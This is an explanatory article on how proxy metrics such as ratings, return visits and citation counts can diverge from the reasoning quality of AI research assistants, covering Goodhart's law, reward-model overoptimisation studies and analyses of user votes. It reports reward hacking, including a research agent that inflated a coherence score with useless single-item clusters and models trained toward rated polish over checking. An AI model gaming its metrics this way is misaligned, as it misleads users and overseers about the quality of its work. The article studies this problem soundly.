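# Proxy metrics and reasoning quality in AI research assistants

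## What AI research assistants do and how their makers measure success

AI research assistants use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find, extract, summarise or analyse evidence. The simpler ones return a list of papers with a sentence or two on each. Deep research tools plan their own searches, work through many sources and write a long report with citations.

The companies and institutes that build these tools need to know whether a new version is better than the last. They would most like to observe whether people who use the tool reach better conclusions, but that takes a long time and a lot of expert labour. So they track numbers that come in every day, such as ratings, return visits and the hours users believe they saved. A tool can improve on all of these numbers while becoming no better, or even worse, at supporting research.

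### From question to cited report

Elicit, a research assistant for scientific literature, launched its automated reports in early 2025, using the effects of microplastic exposure during pregnancy as its example question.

A deep research tool starts with a plan that splits the question into smaller ones, perhaps about how much exposure researchers have measured and which outcomes they have followed in mothers and children. ChatGPT and Gemini show the user the plan and let them change it before the search begins, according to Exame's *Deep research para executivos* (2026). Elicit instead suggests ways to clarify the question.

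The assistant then searches for sources. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how the company's Claude models do this. A lead agent (a language model that uses tools in a loop) hands parts of the question to three to five subagents, which search at the same time. Anthropic instructs the subagents to start with short, broad queries and then narrow them, because early agents tended to write long, specific queries that returned very little. Each subagent sends back a condensed version of its findings, and the lead agent either starts another round or stops. Other tools search only scholarly papers. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI that is integrated with the academic search engine Semantic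 Scholar. Asta retrieves candidates from a scholarly corpus and re-ranks them before it writes anything.

A search returns far more sources than a report can use, so the tool has to select among them. Elicit models its screening of papers on the systematic review, a literature review with explicit rules for what to include. Tools that search the open web depend more on the search engine's ranking and the model's own sorting. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank high in search results, over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. For the microplastics question, such an agent could cite a wellness site's summary instead of the underlying study. Anthropic writes that adding advice on source quality to the agents' prompts helped.

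Extraction means pulling particular facts out of the chosen sources, such as how many women took part, how the researchers measured exposure, and what they found. Finding a single fact can take several steps. Ought's *AMA*, a 2022 question-and-answer session with the non-profit laboratory that first built Elicit, gives the example of whether a study was double-blind. That question breaks down into whether there was a placebo and whether participants and researchers knew who received it, and eventually into whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo.

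During synthesis, the model combines these facts into conclusions, and it matters how the sources relate to one another. Five papers on microplastics that all report on the same group of women are much closer to one finding than to five. Elicit mentions the risk of mistaking such papers for separate findings in its help pages.

In Anthropic's system, a separate agent adds citations after the report is written, using the collected documents to find where references belong. A citation added this way records a match between a sentence and a document, but not how the model came to write the sentence. Elicit attaches exact quotations to its claims, which makes the match easier to check, and Asta opens a card with the relevant excerpt.

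The process takes between a few minutes and half an hour. Users can follow the links in the finished report, but the report doesn't show which relevant studies the search missed. In May 2026 Elicit published accuracy figures for separate steps, using 994 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence: 95% for search recall (the share of relevant studies that the search finds), 97% for screening abstracts, 99% for screening full texts and 96% for extraction. If each figure is the share of relevant material that a step preserves, and the losses are independent, about 88% remains after all four. This rough estimate relies on Elicit's own figures and doesn't include the synthesis step.

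### The tools in late 2026 and their users

Quick Online Tips' *8 Best AI Tools for Research (Free, With Real Sources)* (2026) sorts AI research tools by what they search. Elicit covers more than 125 million academic papers, and Consensus answers questions from peer-reviewed work. Perplexity searches the web. The deep research products of the large AI laboratories (ChatGPT deep research, Gemini Deep Research and Claude's Research mode) search both the web and the user's own files. Publishers have also entered the market. *Elsevier Expands LeapSpace™ with New Agentic Capabilities* (2026) describes an assistant that draws on more than 20 million peer-reviewed articles and books.

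The users are a mixed group. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) names people in finance, science, policy and engineering, as well as shoppers choosing a car. Exame writes for executives who want an overview of their sector before a planning meeting. Researchers and clinicians use Consensus, though UBC Wiki's *Consensus* warns that it should not replace structured searching or reading papers. A specialist in reproductive health might notice a missing study in the microplastics report. An executive or a worried parent probably would not, and either may still give the report a thumbs-up.

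### What there is to measure

Research assistants are meant to provide research value, which means conclusions that are true, supported and important, and that the user understands. Reasoning quality is how well conclusions follow from the evidence, including the handling of contrary evidence and uncertainty. An assistant can have one without the other, since careful reasoning from an incomplete set of papers can lead to a false conclusion, and a lucky guess can be true. An epistemic tool is any tool whose purpose is to help people form accurate beliefs or reason better. Research assistants are epistemic tools, at least by intention. Ought, for example, said that it would succeed if Elicit "radically increases the amount of good reasoning in the world".

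No single test captures all of that. It does divide into parts that a person with enough time can check:

- whether the claims are true, which may mean going past the cited source to better evidence;
- whether each source really supports the sentence that cites it (a true sentence can carry a useless reference);
- whether the report is complete, or omits studies that would change the answer;
- whether contrary findings get a fair hearing, with the same scrutiny of their methods as the favourable ones;
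- whether the stated confidence fits the evidence, so that a result from one small study does not read like settled knowledge;
- what the user understands afterwards, for instance whether she can explain why the studies disagree.

Developers do check some of these. Anthropic had a language model grade reports on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Perplexity and Harvard, grades reports on accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citations. Neither scheme measures the last item on the list, because both grade a text without involving a user.

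### The usual proxies

A proxy metric is something measurable that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. The most familiar one in this field is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shows that a user was pleased or annoyed enough to click. Few users do; on Asta, they rated fewer than 2% of reports. A larger problem is that users can only mark down errors they notice. Zhong and colleagues built their benchmark from "high-difficulty" requests, which they identified by a thumbs-down or other signs of displeasure. This method would have left out requests where the tool failed but the user was satisfied.

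Preference votes, in which a user picks the better of two answers to the same question, avoid the problem of people using star ratings differently. However, they don't measure how good either answer is. Both microplastics reports may overlook the same important study, and one of them will still win. Makers run similar comparisons with specialists. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) reports the win rate of Google's new agent against its predecessor in an internal expert evaluation. Experts can spot a report's flaws better than most users can, but a win rate still doesn't show how often the winner was right.

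Retention, the share of users who come back, can be measured without a survey, but it doesn't show why they return. A user may come back because the first report was excellent or because it was confusing, and a user who got a complete answer may have no reason to return. Haddad and colleagues use clicks through to papers as their main sign of success, partly because such clicks predict that a user will return. Clicks therefore serve as a proxy for return visits, which are a proxy for satisfaction, which is a proxy for research value. The researchers have data on the link between clicks and return visits, but the link between satisfaction and research value is in doubt.

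Self-estimated time saved is further from a real benefit than it sounds, because users must guess how long the work would have taken without the tool, and an hour of skipped reading counts as a gain even if the reading would have caught a mistake. In its account of its progress in 2021, Ought reported about 1,500 monthly users for Elicit. By August 2022 it reported that more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, that about 10,000 used it each month, and that users said it saved them roughly one to two hours a week. By 2025, Elicit's *Analyze research papers at superhuman speed* claimed over 2 million users and savings of "up to 5 hours per week", which is a maximum, whereas the earlier figure was a typical range. These numbers are decent evidence that people found the tool useful, but they don't measure whether it led to more good reasoning.

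Ought's chief operating officer, posting on a forum as jungofthewon, called payment one of the best indicators of value and added that Ought would probably run a more formal evaluation at some point, similar to a randomised trial.

The remaining proxies are counts. The number of reports a tool produces, or of papers its users publish, measures activity, not whether any of the output was correct or useful. The number of citations is a more plausible measure of quality because more sources can mean a more thorough search, and Haas and Tadepalli list "significantly more sources" among the improvements in Google's agent. But a citation count gives a content farm the same weight as a clinical trial, and it counts each of the five papers on one group of women separately.

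Some makers combine several measures. For its 2025 launch, Elicit asked 17 PhD-level researchers to produce reports on 29 questions in their own fields, using Elicit and competing tools, and to judge accuracy, support and usefulness. Elicit scored highest, with 7.3 out of 10, and the company claimed a median saving of 16 hours per report. Ratings from experts in their own fields are an improvement on anonymous thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the company ran the comparison itself and left the full method for later publication, so outsiders could not tell from the announcement where the 16-hour figure came from.

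### How a measure becomes a target

A flawed measure does limited harm while people only monitor it. Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy, holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. This can happen in three ways at a company that builds research assistants.

Developers use scores most directly in model training. OpenAI trained deep research by reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. In this method, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* likewise describes an agent specifically trained to "maximize report quality". What the model learns depends on how its attempts are scored. Factual questions can be scored against an answer key,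 but open-ended reports have none, so developers may use a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict human ratings. If human raters like confident prose, the reward model will learn to score it highly, and training will make it more common.

A/B tests change the product rather than the model. The company gives random groups of users different versions and compares the versions on an automatically logged metric. Suppose one version of the microplastics report opens with a plain verdict and another with the weaknesses of the studies. If more readers of the first version come back the next week, the company ships that version. This can happen even if nobody on the team wants an overconfident report, and after fifty such tests the product has moved a long way in whatever direction raises the metric.

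Managers' goals have an effect even earlier, by influencing which features get built. A team whose quarterly target is more returning users has a reason to work on reminders and faster answers. It has less reason to build something like Elicit's early "possible critiques" feature, which looked for papers that reached different conclusions, unless somebody can show that critiques bring people back. Companies publish much less about their internal targets and product tests than about their training methods, so there is little public evidence on these last two routes.

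### Why research is a hard case

Makers of many products correct imperfect metrics against results. A programmer can run the code that an assistant wrote, and a navigation app soon has data on whether the driver arrived. For research, the result may come decades later. The evidence on whether a report gave sound advice about microplastics could depend on the health of children who are not yet born, and by then nobody will connect the outcome to a report from 2026. Ought wrote that outcomes are unavailable for reasoning about the long term, which was one of its arguments for supervising the steps of reasoning instead.

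The user cannot easily fill the gap either. She asked because she did not know the literature, and a thorough check would take most of the hours the tool was supposed to save. She also cannot safely rely on the report's tone. At launch, OpenAI acknowledged that deep research often failed to convey uncertainty accurately and might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour.

Makers respond by testing on questions with known answers. Anthropic found its automated judge especially effective when a question had a clear answer, such as which pharmaceutical companies have the three largest research budgets. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks on which several experts would agree about what a good answer looks like. Both choices are reasonable for a benchmark, but they exclude many of the contested questions for which people most need help with their reasoning.

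Users' motives also make success harder to measure. One participant in the 2022 session asked Ought whether better literature search might strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Ought took the worry seriously and distinguished people who end up with one-sided evidence by accident from people who look for it. It hoped to make good reasoning as easy as one-sided reasoning for the first group, but conceded that Elicit might serve the second slightly better than the alternatives available at the time. A user who wants support for an existing belief may well rate a one-sided report highly, come back the next week and truthfully say that it saved her an afternoon.

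## Why optimising a proxy can lower the quality it stands for

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure, but the law does not explain how this happens. The mechanism matters to a company that builds research assistants, because some only waste part of its effort, while others leave users with worse reports than before. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, which often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

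The regressional variant of Goodhart's law comes from noise, since selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. Suppose a company tries twenty versions of its assistant and ships the one with the most thumbs-up. That version is probably better than average, but it probably also had some luck, such as a week of easy questions from users.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Thirty sources may well be better than five, but a tool that maximises citations will go on to cite three hundred, most of them unnecessary. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a real case in which a research agent had to sort material into a hierarchy of clusters and was scored on coherence (roughly, how well the items in a cluster belong together). The agent raised its score by making ever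 smaller clusters, until the deep levels of the hierarchy held single items, which were perfectly coherent but useless as clusters. The developers restricted the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but in 15 runs the agent never met all three of their usability criteria at once.

In the causal variant, the designer's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. On Asta, users who click through to papers are more likely to return, perhaps because interesting papers lead to both. If designers removed the excerpts from Asta's reports, users would have to click to see any evidence, so clicks would go up. But the papers would be no more interesting, so there would be no reason to expect more return visits.

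Finally, in the adversarial variant, someone with different goals may exploit the proxy. Content farms design pages to exploit search rankings, and a research agent that trusts a high rank, as Anthropic's early agents seem to have done, will pick up exactly those pages.

### Picking the best-rated report

Suppose each report's rating is its value plus a random error, where value and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). The variances add up to 2, so the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the best-rated of 100 reports has an expected rating of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the ratings, so on average each accounts for half of the top rating, and the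 report's expected value is only about 1.77.

The report's rating is twice its actual value. Choosing by rating still helped a great deal, since the average report has a value of 0 and even a perfect judge would have found a report worth only 2.51.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed value and error:

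expected value = average value + (rating − average rating) × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If the standard deviation of the error doubles to 2, the fraction at the end falls from one half to one fifth. The top-rated of 100 reports then has an expected rating of 5.61 and an expected value of 1.12, a higher rating but a lower value than with the smaller error. The fraction is always positive, so if this kind of error is the rating's only flaw, a higher rating still means a higher expected value, and optimising the rating does no harm.

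*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to beat: "just use Bayes!" This means shrinking each rating towards the average according to how noisy it is. Suppose one version of a tool has a rating of 3 from a handful of users, with an error variance of 4, and another has a rating of 2 from many users, with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected values are then 0.6 and 1.6, so the company should ship the version with the lower rating.

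### A higher rating and a worse report

Optimising a rating can lower quality only if the tool can raise the rating at the expense of quality. Noise alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the tool has ten units of effort for each report and divides them between checking (reading the sources closely and comparing claims against them) and polish (fluent prose and tidy headings). The report's value equals the units spent on checking. Its rating equals those units plus twice the units spent on polish, because readers notice polish more easily.

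| Version of the tool | Effort available | Checking | Polish | Rating | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Fourth, even split | 10 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Fourth, trained to maximise the rating | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

In the first four rows, the company always splits its effort evenly between checking and polish, and only the budget grows. The rating in these rows is three times the value, so an analyst who checked whether ratings track quality would find a perfect correlation. The company then trains the tool to maximise the rating on a fixed budget of ten units of effort. Moving a unit from checking to polish raises the rating by one point and lowers the value by one, so the rating is always 20 minus the value. The correlation is now perfectly negative, although the readers' tastes haven't changed.

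The analyst's arithmetic was correct, but her data came from a period when nobody varied the split, so it could not show the effect of changing it. She could have measured that effect by holding the budget fixed and having experts assess reports with different splits. Surrogates, the early measurements that companies use to predict later outcomes, carry the same risk.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call a proxy misweighted when it covers the right qualities in the wrong proportions. The example still holds if polish matters somewhat, as long as it matters less than checking. They trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments, and in some of them the agents' behaviour changed abruptly as they became more capable. A proxy that did no visible damage with one model may therefore do damage with a more capable one.

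### How quality rises and then falls

The table goes straight from an even split to the maximum rating, but real optimisation is gradual, and quality may improve for a while before it declines. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, traced that path in 2022. Human judgements cost too much to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They had it choose between pairs of answers and used its choices to train smaller proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

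The experiments used two methods to optimise the proxy score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With either method, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To compare amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For every possible answer, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, and then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

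KL = sum over answers of P(new) × log(P(new) / P(old))

The KL divergence of a model's new behaviour from its old behaviour is zero if nothing has changed. If a model used to open half of its reports with a flat verdict and now opens 90% of them that way, the divergence for that one choice is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

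Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two simple curves fitted the change in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Here a reflects how quickly the gains come and b how quickly overoptimisation reduces them. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b = 5, where the gain is 2.5, and falls back to zero at d = 10. A d of 5 is a KL divergence of 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion answers per question, so nobody would reach that peak. But if b is 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, which is feasible. Gao and colleagues found that b shrinks smoothly as the proxy reward model gets larger, so a better proxy can be optimised much further before quality starts to fall.

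The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With the same constants, the peak is at a d of about 8,100, far beyond any sensible training run. With b = 0.4, it moves to about 4.5. A value of b that is harmless for one method therefore can't be assumed harmless for the other.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They interpreted regressional effects as reducing *a*, and extremal effects as mostly responsible for *b*. They didn't expect adversarial effects from models of that generation, and warned that the curves might no longer hold for more capable ones.

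For research assistants, the biggest limitation is that the gold model only stands in for human raters. The experiment measures the gap between a learned proxy and the raters, but not the gap between what raters choose and what they would want if they knew more. The second gap appears when a user can't tell that the report on microplastics omits an important study, and it would remain even if a reward model predicted her ratings perfectly.

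Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. They also tried correcting for length, because models often learn that longer answers win. The correction did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

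Gao and colleagues saw that more preference data helped but didn't find a clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. The developer should therefore increase K in step with log M. With a smaller K, the developer misses improvements that the data could support, and with a larger one, the developer risks overoptimisation.

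Because of the logarithm, the ceiling on the gain rises slowly with more data. In the bare formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula fitted well, though a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxy. They haven't yet tested it with human preferences, which is the case that matters for a company with millions of thumbs-up ratings.

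### What an incomplete measure leaves out

The curves show what happened in particular experiments. Theorists have also looked for conditions under which harm has to follow. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a system with limited resources that can change several features of the world, all of which people care about. The proxy counts only some of these features. If the system reaches the proxy's maximum, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because, as long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the system can lower it a little, use the freed resources on a feature that counts, and get a higher score.

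One illustration is a recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An even balance gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. If the system maximises a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, those two reach about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. According to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), industry experience suggests that search engines tuned to one ranking score may likewise do worse on clicks, reading time and resistance to spam.

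A total of 14.1 is less than 20, but it might be more than the system started with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when the loss has no limit. Their condition is that, for any level of value, the set of feasible states that reach it must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns typically produce this situation. If the condition holds, and at least one omitted feature can fall far enough, then optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually lowers overall value below any given level.

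In the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because features often can't fall very far. In his example, value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither x nor y can be negative, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to 20. Maximising the proxy leads to a value of about 4.25, which is a loss from a starting point of x = y = 3, where the value is 6, but a small gain from x = y = 2, where it is 4. The condition is too strong because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail in those cases too.

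Neth suggests a condition, Actual Balance, under which maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they are now. It holds when the proxy omits some feature that is currently above its minimum, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The tool in the table meets this condition when it splits its effort evenly, since a report with no checking is worth less than the current one, however elegant its prose. The danger is greatest for good tools, because a tool that never checked anything would not meet the condition and could safely optimise for ratings, with no checking to lose.

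These results concern the long run and don't show how soon the decline begins. A proxy can also go wrong without omitting anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy rewards the real goal generously but also gives a small reward for a step on the way to it. After reaching the goal, the system goes a long time without any reward, so it gets the best average score by staying at the intermediate step forever. Similarly, a research agent that earned a little credit for every relevant paper it found might score best by continuing to search and never reaching a conclusion.

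### Rare but enormous errors

The harm from selecting on a noisy rating depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that a very high rating usually reflects some real value. If they are heavy-tailed, the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so a very high rating can be mostly error. Suppose a company ranked reports by how often people shared them. The top report would most likely be there because an account with a million followers shared it, and it might be no better than average.

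Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a rating's error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of what passes falls back to the average before selection as the required rating rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, higher scores go with lower value among the top scorers.

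Developers usually limit overoptimisation with a penalty on the KL divergence, which keeps the trained model close to the original. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can't be relied on when the errors in the ratings are heavy-tailed. A model can behave like the original almost all the time and, very rarely, produce an answer that is rated far too highly. These rare answers can raise its average rating without limit while the divergence stays close to zero.

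The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined don't seem to have heavy-tailed errors. The scores that two open models gave to tens of thousands of texts had mostly bell-shaped distributions, with one ambiguous result, and the researchers found little when they deliberately searched for text with extreme scores. But light-tailed errors that are independent of value should not cause any overoptimisation, and Gao and colleagues observed plenty of it. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors depend on value.

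If the errors in ratings depend on quality, selecting for high ratings can backfire even when the errors average out to zero at every level of quality. Suppose that raters judge excellent and terrible reports exactly right, but judge middling ones with a lot of noise. The highest ratings will then go mostly to middling reports that got lucky, and stricter selection won't raise quality above the upper end of the middling range. This example, adapted from Kwa and colleagues, seems realistic for research, where readers could easily disagree about a report that looks competent but has a hidden gap.

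### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Ratings can still be useful to a company. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of value, more optimisation is always better, and the only drawback is that the winner may turn out less impressive than its score. Optimisation is also safe if the features that the proxy omits can't change. For example, a company could reserve five of the ten units of effort for checking, as a fixed rule, and use ratings to decide how to spend the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that gains on the proxy are real gains as long as everything else stays constant, but things that nobody measures are hard to hold constant.

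A little optimisation usually helps, even when the proxy is imperfect. On the best-of-n curve with a = 1 and b = 0.1, choosing the best of 16 answers yields almost half of the maximum gain, and with b = 0.2 it yields nearly four fifths. Most products also have faults that lower their ratings and can be fixed without reducing accuracy, such as crashing, misreading questions or putting the answer too late in a report. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small steps improve overall value if the proxy covers the features that matter most at the moment and the system doesn't waste resources. Without those conditions, even the first step can do harm. For example, the evenly split tool in the table loses value with every unit it moves to polish.

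Changing the proxy during optimisation also helps. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers split the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, and train a new reward model on fresh judgements before each, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, and the fresh judgements don't address ordinary noise. Neth discusses a looser strategy, which he calls "chill optimization", of following the best available proxy until things start getting worse and then looking for a better one. This requires knowing only whether value is going up or down.

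Measuring the real quality of a research assistant's work is expensive, but it may be worthwhile. Neth points out that measuring the real goal is worth it whenever doing so costs less than the value lost by maximising the proxy. A company doesn't need experts to audit every report, only enough of them to notice a decline in quality. It can't rely on the rating to reveal that decline, because in the experiments of Gao and colleagues the proxy score was still rising after the gold score had begun to fall.

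## What users' ratings and votes reward

Citations may raise a tool's ratings without improving its work. Readers who don't open the sources can't tell whether the citations reflect careful checking or only make a report look well checked. Several teams have collected ratings or votes on cited answers and compared them with their own separate assessments of the citations. They disagree about whether people reward good citations or just a large number of them.

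### Four search engines in 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, tested four popular search engines that answered in prose with citations. They put 1,450 questions to each, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the answers. They first rated each answer's "perceived utility", meaning how helpful and informative it seemed, on a five-point scale. They then opened the cited pages and judged whether these supported the text.

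The researchers used these judgements to calculate citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. They also measured how closely each engine copied its sources, using BLEU, a score for overlapping wording.

| Engine | Perceived utility (out of 5) | Citation precision | Overlap with sources (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 30.0 |
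| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 28.6 |

The correlation between rated utility and citation precision is −0.96, close to a perfect inverse relationship (−1). If that held for research assistants in general, a company that released its highest-rated version would tend to release the one with the least accurate citations.

Liu and colleagues think copying explains the pattern. A web page nearly always supports text that an engine has copied from it, but the copied text may not answer the question. One All Souls question was whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. The search results were mostly about biological evolution, and Bing Chat copied from them, so its answer was accurately cited but irrelevant.

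If this is right, the workers were penalising irrelevance, which citation precision doesn't measure, rather than rewarding bad citations. A company that optimised citation precision alone could score very well by copying whatever its search returned. But the explanation doesn't fit all four engines. YouChat copied more closely than Perplexity, yet it had less accurate citations and a higher rating.

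Four data points can't support a strong conclusion. Each is an engine's average over many answers, so the correlation doesn't show that people preferred the worse-cited answers from any one engine. If utility and precision were unrelated, four random points would still produce a correlation this strong, positive or negative, about 4% of the time. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval runs from almost −1 to slightly above zero. NeevaAI and Perplexity had nearly the same precision, so the pattern depends on Bing Chat and YouChat. Without Bing Chat, the correlation weakens to −0.78. The engines' average ratings also span less than 0.3 points.

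### Votes from the public

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected far more data for *Search Arena*. From March to May 2025, visitors to their website could ask a question, read answers from two anonymous AI search tools side by side, and vote for the better one. The dataset contains 12,652 votes and covers 11,650 users in 136 countries. Unlike the Mechanical Turk workers, these voters had asked the questions themselves and knew what they wanted to find out.

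To see what the votes rewarded, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise contests into a ranking. It gives each competitor a strength, s, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference in strength:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two equally strong tools each win half of the time, and a tool that is one point stronger wins 73% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit the votes. Researchers can then test whether some feature of the answers, such as length, also affects the result, by replacing the difference in strength with

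s_A − s_B + β × (difference in the feature)

If β is positive, answers with more of the feature win more often than expected from the tools' strength. With a β of 0.29, an answer one unit ahead on the feature beats an answer from an equally strong tool 57% of the time. The units are normalised, so one unit is not one word or one citation.

Users tended to prefer longer answers (the coefficient was 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the quality of the citations mattered. For about 800 conversations, they downloaded the cited pages and had a language model label whether each citation supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to its claim. Human experts checked some of the labels. Supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly the same coefficient, 0.29 and 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, though the sample may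 have held too few of them to measure one.

Users may count citations without reading them, but the votes don't prove it. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations, and they describe no adjustment for answer length in this part of the analysis. A longer answer makes more claims and so tends to contain more citations of every kind. Users who voted for long answers because of their content would therefore raise both coefficients, even if they never looked at a citation.

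The number of citations may also reflect how thoroughly a tool searched. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 64% of its contests when set to take in many search results and 58% on the medium setting, and the larger setting also led to more citations. In the voting data, a preference for better-researched answers would therefore look like a preference for citations.

Some of the irrelevant citations were less obvious mistakes, where the source covered a related topic or the claim went slightly beyond what the page said. To notice these, a user would have to open the page and check the claim against it.

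The effect of citation count also varied with the type of question. It was largest when users asked for an analysis, the category closest to a research question, and not significant when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. Users can test a bug fix but not an analysis, so the number of citations may sway them most when they have little else to judge an answer by.

### Votes from researchers

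*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar contest for questions about scientific literature, but the voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. When a second expert from a related field judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the original voter 82% of the time.

They also standardised the answers more strictly. Both language models in a contest received the same 30 passages from scientific papers and wrote in plain text, and any leftover formatting was removed. Voters therefore compared how the two models used the same evidence, whereas in Search Arena each tool did its own searching.

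| Feature of the answer | Miroyan and colleagues (public) | Zhao and colleagues (researchers) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (together with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | (included above) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Researchers favoured answers whose citations supported the text and marked down those whose citations did not. The number of citations hardly mattered to them, and length mattered less than half as much as it did to the public. With equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead in unsupportive citations would win about 46% of the time among researchers, while an answer one unit ahead in irrelevant citations would win 57% of the time in the public votes.

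In August 2026, Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed the same platform's data in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, and their results made the researchers who voted look even more discerning. They used 12,249 SciArena votes to estimate the effects of several features at once, allowing for differences between models, subjects and types of question. An answer that was one standard deviation ahead in number of citations was 3.55 percentage points less likely to win. The effect of length was no longer distinguishable from zero. Voters favoured content that the other answer lacked, which raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points. The preference for longer answers that Zhao and colleagues found may therefore have been partly a preference for more content.

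The negative effect of citation count is easy to misread, because Hou and colleagues also included the diversity of the citations, which they measured as

diversity = −(sum over sources of p × log2 p)

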